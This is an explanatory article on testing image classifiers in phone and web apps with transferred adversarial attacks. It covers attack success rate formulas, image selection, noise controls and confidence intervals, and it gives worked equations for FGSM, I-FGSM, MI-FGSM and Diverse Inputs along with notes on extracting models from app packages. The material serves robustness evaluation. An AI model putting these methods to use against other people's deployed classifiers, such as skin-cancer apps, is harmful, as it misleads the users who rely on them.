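# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers in mobile and web apps with transferred attacks

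## Image classifiers inside apps and attacks that carry over between models

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as kinds of flower or types of skin lesion. Many phone apps and websites contain one. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, deliberate change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and that a change designed to fool one model often fools others too. An outside tester can therefore test an app without being able to inspect its model. The tester uses their own model to create altered pictures, gives them to the app and measures the share it gets wrong, which is called the attack success rate.

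### From photograph to label

When someone points a plant-identification app at a rose, the camera produces a grid of pixels, usually thousands across. Each pixel is three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the brightness of red, green and blue. The app's code then turns the photograph upright and shrinks it to the one size the model accepts. EfficientNet-Lite0, the classifier that Google's *Image classification task guide* recommends as a starting point, takes 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

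Next the app normalises these numbers, which means converting them to the scale used to train the model. The formula in Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* is (value − mean) / standard deviation. For MobileNet, a common family of phone models, the mean and standard deviation are both 127.5, so 0 becomes −1 and 255 becomes 1. An app that skips this step may still produce answers, but they will be worse.

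The model turns the normalised numbers into a list of scores, one for each category and usually between 0 and 1. EfficientNet-Lite0 produces 1,000 scores because its makers trained it on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. A separate list of labels gives the category name for each position in the list of scores. In an example from *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the third position stands for "rose". The app may then discard low scores, hide some categories, translate the names and show only the best match. Some apps add advice. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes a skin-cancer app that answers a photograph with a melanoma prediction and a referral to a dermatologist. A tester who sees only this final text is missing most of what the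 model computed.

Google measured about 24 milliseconds for the whole sequence on a Pixel 6 phone, and about 10 milliseconds for a quantised version of the same model, which stores its numbers at lower precision, as 8-bit integers. Quantisation makes the file smaller and the app faster, but it also makes the model on the phone slightly different from the one the developer trained.

### On the phone or on a server

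An app can classify images on the user's phone or tablet, or in the browser, using a model called an on-device classifier. Google's *Image Classifier* page offers developers ready code for Android, iOS and websites. An app can also send the photograph to a server. The phone only takes the picture, sends the request and displays the reply, while the model stays on the developer's machines.

Developers usually keep the model on the device so that the app responds without waiting for a server, photographs stay on the phone, and the app works offline. Google also cites size and power consumption, and Apple promotes its own system on much the same grounds on its *Core ML* page. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of security research on such models, adds that regulation in healthcare and finance typically limits the transfer of sensitive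 data to outside servers. In exchange, developers accept smaller models and more maintenance. Google reports on its *Build once, run everywhere* page that more than 250,000 applications use LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), its software for running models on devices, though that figure covers models of every kind.

The main security difference between server-side and on-device classifiers is who has the model file. A developer who runs the model on a server can keep the file private, count requests, and block anyone who sends too many. An on-device classifier ships with the app, so everyone who installs the app, including testers and attackers, has the file and can run the model as often as they like.

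### Adversarial examples and transferred attacks

Write x for the numbers that make up a photograph and y for its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered picture x' that someone has made so that a classifier gets it wrong:

x' = x + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Here δ is the list of changes, one for each number in x, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one number.

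Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of the brightness range, and 8/255 is a common choice. If a pixel's red value is 120, ε = 8/255 allows an attack to change it to any value from 112 to 128, and green and blue may each move by up to eight steps too. A red value of 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, the minimum. Eight steps are about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. But the limit applies to each of the 150,528 numbers separately, so an attack may change all of them at once.

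The scale matters when comparing studies. After the normalisation above, values run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so the same eight steps come to about 0.063. A tester who applies 8/255 (about 0.031) directly to normalised values unintentionally halves the budget. Quantisation does not round away a change of this size, because with the settings Google lists for quantised MobileNet, one step of brightness is almost exactly one step of the model's input.

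A transferred attack uses a surrogate model, f, to attack a target model, g, which runs inside the app or behind the web service. The surrogate belongs to the tester, who knows all its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The tester can therefore calculate, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the correct label less likely, and then shift each number in that direction, within the budget. Attack algorithms differ mainly in how they choose and repeat these shifts. Once f(x') ≠ y, the tester gives the same x' to g, and the attack has carried over if g(x') ≠ y.

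In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the tester picks one wrong label t beforehand and succeeds only if g(x') = t. Cao and colleagues show a photograph that a model labels "rose" and an altered copy that it labels "tulips". This is a successful untargeted attack, but it would be a successful targeted attack only if the tester had chosen "tulips" as t.

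Attacks carry over because models trained on similar data learn similar decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible pictures where the answer switches from one label to another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Boundaries*, trace this observation to papers by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015. They explain that even networks of different design can have borders that run close together around the same picture, so a change that pushes the picture across one border often pushes it across the other as well. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines transferability through the attack's success rate on the second model, so it depends on the pair of models as well as the attack.

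### Three levels of access

The attacks a tester can run depend on the tester's access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. Attacks are usually called white-box if the attacker has access to the target model's structure and weights, and black-box if not. Distinguishing three situations is useful when testing apps.

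In the most open case, the tester can take the model out of the app, since Android developers commonly store it as a file in the app package. The tester can then run the model on a desktop computer, read every score, compare the weights with those of public models and attack the model directly, without a surrogate. Researchers have to rebuild the model first, because phone formats keep only what it needs to produce answers and leave out what a tester needs to calculate harmful changes to an image. In a 2024 study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 92.6% of 244 models. Their direct attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes how an attacker who opens just one copy of an app can make images that also fool the same app on other people's phones.

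Many developers encrypt or otherwise hide the model file, and Apple offers encryption as an option. But the app still has to run the model, so a tester who controls the phone can sometimes call it inside the app without being able to read its weights. Cao and colleagues did this by adding code to a copy of each app to pass pictures to the model and record its labels. With this access, a tester can collect as many outputs as time allows. That is enough to count errors over thousands of altered and unaltered pictures, to run a query-based attack, which improves one picture step by step using the target's outputs, or to train a surrogate to imitate the target.

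Often the tester can only use the app as a customer does, by choosing a photograph or pointing the camera and then reading the result on the screen. The same is true of most classifiers that run on servers, although some services also sell direct access and return scores. Testing each picture this way takes time or money. The app may show only a single label, or nothing if the score was low, and the tester has to decide whether "Rosa canina" counts as correct for a picture labelled "rose". Query-based attacks that need hundreds of answers for one picture are therefore impractical.

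Transferred attacks are most useful to this tester. Calculating the harmful direction for g requires g's weights, and finding it by trial and error requires too many answers from the app. The same calculation on the surrogate takes only computing time, and each finished picture then needs a single answer from the app. However, the result depends on the surrogate. If few pictures carry over, the app's model may be robust, or the surrogate may be too unlike it. A tester who had only Zhou and colleagues' 10.23% figure, and not their other one, would have badly underestimated how easily those models fail.

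At every level, a tester also has an advantage over an attacker because the tester can freely choose the pictures. To mislead somebody else's app, an attacker must get the altered picture into that person's phone. Huang and colleagues call this a strong and less practical assumption because users normally control the input.

Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" loosely, so the label alone doesn't show how much the attacker knew about the model. The survey by Huang and colleagues classifies Smart App Attack, a 2022 study of Android apps by Huang and Chen, as grey-box. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call it grey-box in their text but black-box in their table. Cao and colleagues object that an earlier attack by Huang, Hu and Chen, presented as black-box, still needed the target model's structure or weights.

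### Research on on-device models up to 2026

For a review published in May 2026, Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched the academic database Scopus for work from 2019 to 2025 on the security of models that run on phones and other small devices. Of 260 distinct publications, 61 met their criteria, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. Ten earlier surveys bring the total to 71 papers. Adversarial attacks are the largest group among the 17 attack papers, with six, followed by model theft with four. Of the defence papers, 27 are about protecting the model from theft and ten are about protecting private data. The reviewers found none devoted to defending against adversarial attacks.

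Two of the six papers are the 2021 preprint and 2024 journal version of one study by Cao and colleagues, although the review's own rules exclude earlier versions of included work. Another, GenDroid, attacks an Android malware detector and doesn't involve photographs. That leaves four separate studies of models inside apps. Zhou and colleagues' paper could be added, since it also attacks models, but the reviewers classified it under theft because its main contribution was rebuilding them. Depending on how one counts these papers, the share is between about a quarter and two fifths, so "about a third" is fair, though the literature is very small.

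The claim that defences are missing is more open to dispute. Huang and colleagues do list a defence against adversarial attacks, namely obfuscation, which hides a model's structure and weights behind renamed parts, extra layers or generated code. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include the same tools but count them as protection against theft and reverse engineering. Both views are reasonable, because the usefulness of obfuscation depends on the attack. It hinders a tester who wants to extract the model file and attack it directly. But it must leave the model's answers unchanged, so it doesn't protect against transferred attacks, since a picture that fools the original model will also fool the obfuscated copy.

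The zero may still partly reflect the search. The reviewers' query for defences included "obfuscation" and "trusted execution" but not "robustness" or "adversarial training", which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Yet the reviewers mention adversarial training as a workable defence when they summarise a 2024 survey on microcontrollers by Huckelberry and colleagues. Some research on making small models harder to fool could well be missing from the 44 papers.

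Tsiatsikas and colleagues also report that adversarial attacks succeed between 10.23% and 99.12% of the time. The lower figure is Zhou and colleagues' black-box result on models from phone apps, and the upper one is GenDroid's result on malware. Comparing such percentages requires knowing which inputs each study attacked and which of those it counted.

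## Choosing the test images and calculating the attack success rate

Two testers can run the same attack on the same app and report very different success rates because they used different photographs or divided by different totals. Suppose a tester wants to know how easily transferred attacks fool an app that names garden flowers. The tester collects 200 photographs, 20 of each of ten kinds of flower, and the app names 160 of them correctly before any attack.

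### Finding suitable pictures

A tester first has to work out what the app recognises. Cao and colleagues learned each app's task and category names by trying the app. A few dozen varied photographs are enough to reveal most of a flower app's categories, though rare ones may never appear. If the tester can open the app package, the list of labels may be stored beside the model file, and researchers who survey many apps can use such lists to collect pictures automatically.

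The test images can come from a public dataset, a web search for each label or the tester's own camera. Cao and colleagues used public datasets for eight of their ten apps. The dataset closely matched the task for an app that tells fresh fruit from rotten and for one that names flowers. ImageNet, which they used for apps that identify shopping products and scenes, was a looser match. For the other two apps, which identify plants and actors, they downloaded pictures from Google Images.

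A public dataset usually comes with labels, and other testers can repeat the work with the same files. A web search for "tulip" also returns drawings, tulip-shaped lamps and mislabeled flowers, so a person has to check every picture, as well as remove duplicates. Testers can be surer of the labels on photographs they take themselves, but taking them is slow, and twenty photographs of one rose bush are less useful than one each of twenty bushes.

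The mix of categories affects the success rate because attacks work better on some categories than on others. Suppose an attack fools an app on 20% of daisies and 70% of roses. The success rate is 45% with equal numbers of each but 25% with nine daisies for every rose, although neither the app nor the attack has changed. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) balanced their test set for 60 classifiers that judge whether a picture is real or manipulated. They spread 2,000 pictures evenly over four families of manipulation, covering 36 techniques. All the pictures are manipulated because the study was about fakes that pass as real.

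Resolution matters because the app resizes every picture before classifying it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026), a review and benchmark of transferred attacks, uses a popular set of 1,000 pictures of 299 × 299 pixels and resizes them to 224 × 224. A tester who alters a much larger photograph pixel by pixel has less control over what reaches the model, because shrinking the photograph usually blends neighbouring pixels and opposite changes cancel out. Very small pictures from web pages may lack the detail needed to tell one flower from another.

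The file format can also weaken an attack. Attack algorithms work with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, and JPEG compression also discards fine detail. Several studies test the unrounded values, so Wang, Ge and colleagues advise researchers to save altered pictures as PNG or JPEG files before testing them. The unaltered pictures should go through the same resizing and saving so that the tester can tell the effect of the attack from the effect of compression.

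Overlap with the app's training data is harder to control, because the tester seldom knows which pictures the developer used. If the model was trained on the tester's pictures, the baseline error rate will probably be too low, and the attack success rate may be too low as well. A model tends to give its own training pictures high scores, and Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* that pictures with one score well above the rest are harder to attack. In their tests of seven ImageNet models, attacks transferred more often when a picture's two highest scores were closer together, with a correlation of 0.58 for one common attack method.

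Training the surrogate on the same public dataset that the developer used can instead raise the success rate, because it makes the two models more alike. When Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers matched in other respects, sharing training data raised the rate by 3.19 percentage points with one attack method and by 19.03 points with another. Cao and colleagues therefore advise developers to train on private data. Using new photographs keeps the test images out of the app's training data, but it doesn't prevent the increase that comes from a surrogate trained on the same data as the app.

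### Removing pictures that the app already gets wrong

The flower app misnames 40 of the 200 photographs before any attack, so its baseline error rate is 20%. If the tester counted those 40 as successes, the attack success rate would include errors that the attack didn't cause. Cao and colleagues therefore make adversarial examples only from pictures that the app classifies correctly. Mamede and colleagues apply the same filter, and add that it makes classifiers of different accuracy easier to compare.

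Results from the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest how much it matters to leave out pictures that the model gets wrong without an attack. They divide the number of errors by the number of all altered pictures. On VGG-16, an ordinary network, a group of basic attacks scores from 36.5% to 87.8%. On a model hardened by adversarial training, most of the same attacks, weak or strong, score between 39.7% and 43.6%. This model most likely gets close to 40% of the pictures wrong with no attack at all, since adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The results for targeted attacks fit this explanation, because nearly all of them score 0.3% or less on the hardened model, and an error that the model makes anyway will rarely match a label that the tester picked in advance.

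The pictures that remain after filtering are easier to recognise than average. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only pictures that all seven of their models classified correctly, which left 19,025, about 38% of the original set. For this reason, they describe their work as a best-case analysis.

Filtering separately for each app can also mislead a comparison between apps. Suppose a poor flower app recognises only the 60 clearest photographs. It is attacked on those 60 alone, while a better app is also attacked on difficult photographs, so the poor app may have the lower attack success rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping only inputs that every compared system gets right before the attack, but this common set shrinks with each added system. With either filter, readers also need each app's accuracy without an attack,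 which is a standard item in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences.

### Easy and hard pictures

Some pictures that an app classifies correctly are much easier to attack than others. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, sort pictures by the smallest change that makes a model misclassify them. They call a picture attackable if that change is within a strict limit, and robust if it is above a second, much larger limit.

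Ozbulak and colleagues measured these differences by attacking their 19,025 images on each of the seven models and testing the resulting images on the other six, which makes 42 ordered pairs of models. On average over three attack methods, 585 images transferred in fewer than five pairs, and 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

They also drew 1,000 of the pictures at random, repeated this 10,000 times and compared the success rates. For the same attack and the same two models, the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Chance alone produces a gap of about this size. With 1,000 pictures and a true rate near 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws lie almost four standard deviations above and below the true rate. A single random sample of 1,000 will usually give a rate within about 3 points of the true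 one.

Choosing images by a property that makes them vulnerable is a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't correct the error. Two recent studies describe such properties, and a tester can calculate both without access to the target model.

In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) estimate how vulnerable a picture is by counting the zeros in its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each number in the picture. Where the gradient is zero, a small change has almost no effect. They found that the pictures with the fewest zeros were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly selected ones. The measure carries over between models of different design, so a tester could calculate it on a surrogate. They propose using it to filter pictures before a black-box attack,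 and report that this raises success rates, particularly when the budget is small.

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, do without gradients. Their measure, object texture intensity, relies on the observation that pictures with small objects and weak texture are easier to attack. One program marks the pixels that belong to the main object, and an edge filter measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. The score is the average strength of these changes, with everything outside the object set to zero:

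OTI(x) = (1/N) × Σ |object(x) × texture(x)|

Here N is the number of values in the picture, object(x) is 1 inside the object and 0 outside, and texture(x) is the output of the edge filter. Murky underwater pictures of sturgeon were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above the surface.

Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set by this score and made adversarial examples on two surrogates with ε = 10/255. For the lowest-scoring tenth of the pictures, the average success rate on eight other models was 13.39 points higher than for randomly chosen pictures. Some of this gain may not come from the attack, because they count errors over all the selected pictures and do not mention excluding pictures the models already misclassified. They explain the gain partly by the difficulty of classifying small, faintly textured objects, so models would get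 more of these pictures wrong even without an attack. With targeted attacks, where existing errors hardly count, the advantage was still 6.79 points, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

As an example of how such a filter inflates the rate, suppose the tester of the flower app ranks the 160 clean-correct photographs by texture. The attack fools the app on 52 of the 80 with the weakest texture and on 20 of the other 80. The success rate is 45% (72/160) for the full set, 65% for the weak-texture half and 25% for the strong-texture half. The 65% may be the right figure for an attacker who can choose which picture to submit, but it overstates the risk for flower photographs in general. Readers can tell which of these risks a rate describes only if the tester says how they selected the pictures.

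Testers can also introduce this bias without noticing. To save time, a tester may send the app only the adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate. If the tester divides the successes by the number sent instead of by all clean-correct pictures, the success rate will usually be higher, because the total leaves out the pictures for which the attack failed on the surrogate.

### The formula and its variants

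Cao and colleagues give the basic definition. Of M pictures in the test set, the app classifies T correctly before the attack. The tester makes adversarial examples from those T pictures, and the app gets Q of them wrong:

attack success rate = Q / T

For the fruit app, T was 2,657. Across 16 surrogate models, Q ranged from 637 to 1,503, so the attack success rate, Q/T, ranged from 23.97% to 56.57%.

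In the flower test, M is 200 and T is 160. After the attack, the app gets 72 of the 160 wrong, so the attack success rate is 45%. The tester also altered the 40 photographs that the app had misnamed, and the app now names 8 of them correctly. A change that moves a picture out of a wrong category can, by luck, move it into the right one. The tester could report any of the following figures from these counts.

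| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 72 of 160 clean-correct pictures | 45% |
| Baseline error rate | 40 of 200, before the attack | 20% |
| Errors over all pictures | 72 + 32 of 200, after the attack | 52% |
| Changed answers | at least 72 + 8 of 200 | at least 40% |
| Model-level result at an 80% threshold | 45% is below 80% | not defeated |

**Errors over all pictures.** This figure tells an app's developer how often the app would be wrong if someone attacked every picture. As a measure of the attack it is poor, because an attack that did nothing at all would still score 20%. If b is the baseline error rate, r the attack success rate, and c the share of already misnamed pictures that the attack happens to correct, then

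errors over all pictures = (1 − b) × r + b × (1 − c)

For the flower app this is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52. A reader who knows only the 52% and the 20% can't calculate the attack success rate exactly without also knowing c. If the attack corrected none of the 40 misnamed photographs, r would be 40%, and if it corrected all of them, r would be 65%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' formula for untargeted attacks divides the number of errors by the number of pictures in the set, but the set includes only pictures that were classified correctly before the attack, so their figure equals Q/T.

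A tester whose pictures have no labels can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and may instead count how often the answer changes. That count treats the 8 photographs that the attack corrected as successes, along with any of the other 32 that went from one wrong name to another. The problem can arise with pictures from a web search. Cao and colleagues downloaded theirs without labels and took labels from the app itself, so for those apps a "correct" answer may only mean the same answer as before.

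Suppose the tester picks one wrong flower in advance for each of the 160 photographs and repeats the test with a targeted attack. If the app gives the chosen name for 12 photographs, the targeted rate is 12/160, or 7.5%. Other wrong answers don't count towards this rate. An app that only sorts fruit into fresh and rotten has one possible wrong answer for each picture, so its targeted and untargeted rates count the same kind of error.

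Testers also need a rule for blank answers, because an attack may push the best score below the app's cut-off so that the screen shows nothing. If 10 of the 72 errors on 160 photographs were blank screens, the attack success rate is 45% counting all errors and 39% counting only wrong names. Either figure is defensible if the tester says which one it is. For services that return many labels for one picture, testers also need a label mapping, which lists the answers that count as correct.

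A tester who runs several attacks can count a photograph as a success if any of them fools the app. Suppose the first attack fools the flower app on 72 of the 160 photographs and a second fools it on 60, with 40 photographs common to both. Together the attacks fool the app on 72 + 60 − 40 = 92 photographs, or 57.5%, although neither reaches 50% alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this picture-by-picture count over the average success rate of the best single attack. The count suits tests of defences, which aim to find a model's greatest weakness.

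Mamede and colleagues show how much the success rate depends on which surrogates and attack methods are counted. They made adversarial examples on each of their 60 classifiers with two attack methods and ε = 8/255, then tried them on all the others. For an average surrogate, the success rate was 7.21% with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and 19.52% with the other method, which looks for changes that survive small rotations and shifts. If a success with any of the 59 available surrogates and either method counts, the mean rises to 96.37%. The mean was still 64.48% after they excluded every surrogate that shared the target's network design or had all of the target's manipulated training images in its own training set.

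Mamede and colleagues treat these higher figures as upper bounds. With 59 surrogates and two methods, each picture gets 118 attempts, and under the stricter rule it still gets 60 or 80, depending on the target. The figures therefore don't show how often a single attempt would succeed. An attacker would also have to find out which attempt had worked.

A survey of many apps may report a model-level success rate, which is the share of models that its attack defeated. A model counts as defeated if the attack success rate against it passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the flower app's 45% does not count as a defeat, and ten apps with that rate would have a model-level rate of 0%. Five apps at 85% and five at 5% have the same average attack success rate, 45%, but a model-level rate of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 40% would raise the first group's model-level rate to 100% and leave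 the second group's at 50%. The model-level rate therefore means little without the threshold, and even with it, the apps' individual rates are more informative.

A tester who can also attack the target model directly can divide the transferred rate by the white-box rate on the same target, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues do. If a direct attack fooled the flower app on 90% of the clean-correct photographs, the ratio would be 45/90, or 0.5. A low transferred rate with a high white-box rate indicates that the surrogate was a poor match. If both rates are low, the target model probably resists the attack.

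### Noise and other controls

Some of the 72 errors may have little to do with the attack's calculations, because almost any disturbance can change the app's answer for a photograph close to the border between two categories. To estimate how many, the tester adds random noise of the same size to the 160 photographs that the app classified correctly before the attack, for example by moving each pixel value up or down by the full ε at random, since attacks often use most of the allowed change. The app gets 8 of the noisy photographs wrong, or 5%. The attack's rate of 45% is nine times as high, so most of its effect comes from the direction of the changes rather than their size.

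The tester should then compare the two results picture by picture. If 7 of the 8 photographs that the app misnames with noise are also among the 72 it misnames under attack, then 65 fail only under the attack and one fails only under noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying at least 10,000 noise patterns for each picture, which is feasible for researchers who have the model on their own computer. A tester who submits pictures by hand may manage one or two, which is enough to estimate how often noise changes the app's answer but not to find the worst pattern for each picture.

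Noise can have a large effect when the budget is large. Ozbulak and colleagues applied two kinds of random noise and a change of contrast, within an ε of about 38/255. Just over half of the pictures (9,615 of 19,025) were then misclassified by at least one of the seven models. A picture counted if any model misclassified it after any of these changes, so the share for a single model and change must be lower. Calculated attacks also worked much better on those 9,615 pictures than on the rest.

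Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise a related objection to ε = 16/255, a common choice in research on transferred attacks. At that size, an untargeted attack may succeed because it distorts the picture too much for any model to classify reliably, rather than because the surrogate and the target share a weakness. They therefore use 4/255 for their main untargeted tests, but keep 16/255 for targeted attacks because distortion alone seldom produces one particular wrong label.

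Another check is to repeat the test with several budgets. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the success rate should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, found a much smaller rise. For convolutional networks, a common type of image model, a 16-fold increase in the budget raised the black-box rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The models may have been so fragile that larger budgets added little, or they may have misclassified many of the images before the attack. A baseline error rate and a noise control for the same images would help distinguish these explanations.

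A low success rate also needs a control. Mamede and colleagues first checked their adversarial examples on the classifiers used to make them. The examples fooled those classifiers more than 99.7% of the time on average, so badly made attacks can't explain the weak transfer to other classifiers. Cao and colleagues ran a "blind attack", using a ready-made surrogate that they had not trained on the app's answers. Comparing this attack with one that uses a trained surrogate shows how much the training helps. It doesn't replace a control with random noise, because the blind attack also uses calculated changes.

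### How precise the rate is

Another 160 photographs would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many testers each drew their own random sample and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a share such as Q/T, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With p = Q/T and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[ p + z²/(2T) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/T + z²/(4T²) ) ] / (1 + z²/T)

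For 72 errors in 160 photographs, the interval runs from about 37% to 53%. For the 8 errors under noise, it runs from about 3% to 10%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A model-level verdict can still be unreliable, because the flower app counts as defeated at a threshold of 40%, but its true rate could easily be below that.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/T), gives almost the same interval as the Wilson method for 72 out of 160, but it is unreliable when an attack nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. If an attack fooled an app on none of 20 photographs, the familiar formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

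A small test set gives a less precise estimate of the success rate. If the tester had only 40 clean-correct photographs and the app got 18 wrong, the rate would still be 45%, but the interval would run from about 31% to 60%. The interval is about 55% to 58% for Cao and colleagues' most successful surrogate, which caused 1,503 errors in 2,657 pictures. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 385 clean-correct pictures. Since the flower app misnames a fifth of its photographs, the tester would have to collect about 480.

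These calculations assume that each picture is an independent random draw, so they don't hold for twenty photographs of the same rose bush. They also leave out errors from choosing easy pictures or an unsuitable surrogate. The 65% from weak-texture photographs, for example, would still be inflated even if its interval were narrow.

When a study compares many models, the number of models also limits its precision. Mamede and colleagues had 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack method, but all the pairs came from the same 60 classifiers, so treating them as independent would have made the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. They therefore left out one classifier at a time and recalculated the results to see how much each one mattered. The second attack method had a mean success rate 12.31 points higher than AutoAttack, with a 95% interval from 9.41 to 15.21.

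### When the tester repeats a trial

A model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so submitting one file three times to the same version of an on-device classifier adds little. Repetition is useful when something changes between trials, such as the light in front of a camera, a random crop inside the app or the model behind a web service. The tester then has to combine several answers into one result, and the rule for combining them can greatly change the attack success rate.

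Suppose the app has a 10% chance of misnaming a certain photograph in each trial, and the trials are independent. With three trials, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

while the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Suppose an app misclassifies a photograph in 10% of trials without any attack. If a tester accepts such photographs as clean-correct after one right answer, then counts an attack as successful when any of three altered trials goes wrong, an attack with no effect would score 27.1% if the trials were independent. In practice they are seldom fully independent, since three photographs taken in the same bad light tend to fail together, so the score would lie between 10% and 27.1%. The tester must therefore use the same number of trials and the same rule for the unaltered photographs, the noisy ones and the adversarial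 examples.

A majority vote removes most occasional errors, but it also exaggerates differences by lowering error rates below 50% and raising those above. If an attack makes the app wrong in 60% of trials, a majority vote over three trials gives an error rate of 64.8%, and counting a photograph as wrong if any of its three trials fails gives 93.6%. The tester can avoid both distortions by reporting the share of individual trials that went wrong. Three trials of each of the 160 clean-correct photographs produce 480 answers, but an interval calculated as if there were 480 photographs would be too narrow.

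## Laboratory experiments on which attacks carry over

In laboratory tests of transferred attacks, researchers control the surrogate and the target. They know the training data of both models, can submit thousands of pictures and can change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible with an app. These experiments provide most of the evidence about which attack a tester should choose and how much the success rate depends on the surrogate.

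### Four attack algorithms

The simplest algorithm is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the surrogate's loss, L, a number that rises as the model's scores move away from the correct label. For each number in the picture, FGSM takes only the sign of the gradient, ∇L, which is +1 or −1, and moves the number by the full budget:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 becomes 128 if raising it would increase the loss (a positive gradient) and 112 if raising it would reduce the loss. The attack takes one gradient calculation.

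The gradient describes the loss only close to the starting picture, so the best direction may change during such a long jump. The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes T small steps of size α = ε/T and recalculates the gradient before each one:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here "clip" means moving any number that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps, each step is 1.6/255. Some papers call this attack BIM, and PGD is closely related to it.

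The momentum version, MI-FGSM, chooses each direction from a running total of gradients, g, which starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The term ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it prevents one large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor, μ, sets how much of the old total to keep, and a common choice is 1, which keeps all of it. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times.

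The fourth algorithm, Diverse Inputs (DI), randomly resizes a copy of the current picture before most gradient calculations, typically by up to 10%, and pads it to a fixed size. It calculates the surrogate's gradient for this copy but applies the step to the picture at its normal size. A tester can combine DI with momentum, or average the gradients from several resized copies.

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran all four attacks in their 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255, and ten steps for the iterative attacks. They combined DI with momentum. The table gives the percentage of all 1,000 altered pictures that each model got wrong, including any it would have misclassified without an attack.

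| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| DI with momentum | 98.7 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, but it transfers worse than the simpler FGSM to every target in the table. A tester who picked an attack by its success on the surrogate could therefore pick one that transfers poorly. All four attacks do worst on ViT, whose design differs most from the surrogate's. ViT is a vision transformer, and the other models are convolutional networks.

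### Fitting the surrogate too closely

Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training pictures and then does badly on new ones. Similarly, an adversarial example can depend on accidental details of the surrogate's decision boundary that the target doesn't share. Momentum reduces this problem because a direction that appears in only one step has little effect on the running total. With DI, a change has to work at many sizes and positions, so one that depends on the exact alignment of pixels with the surrogate's filters helps little.

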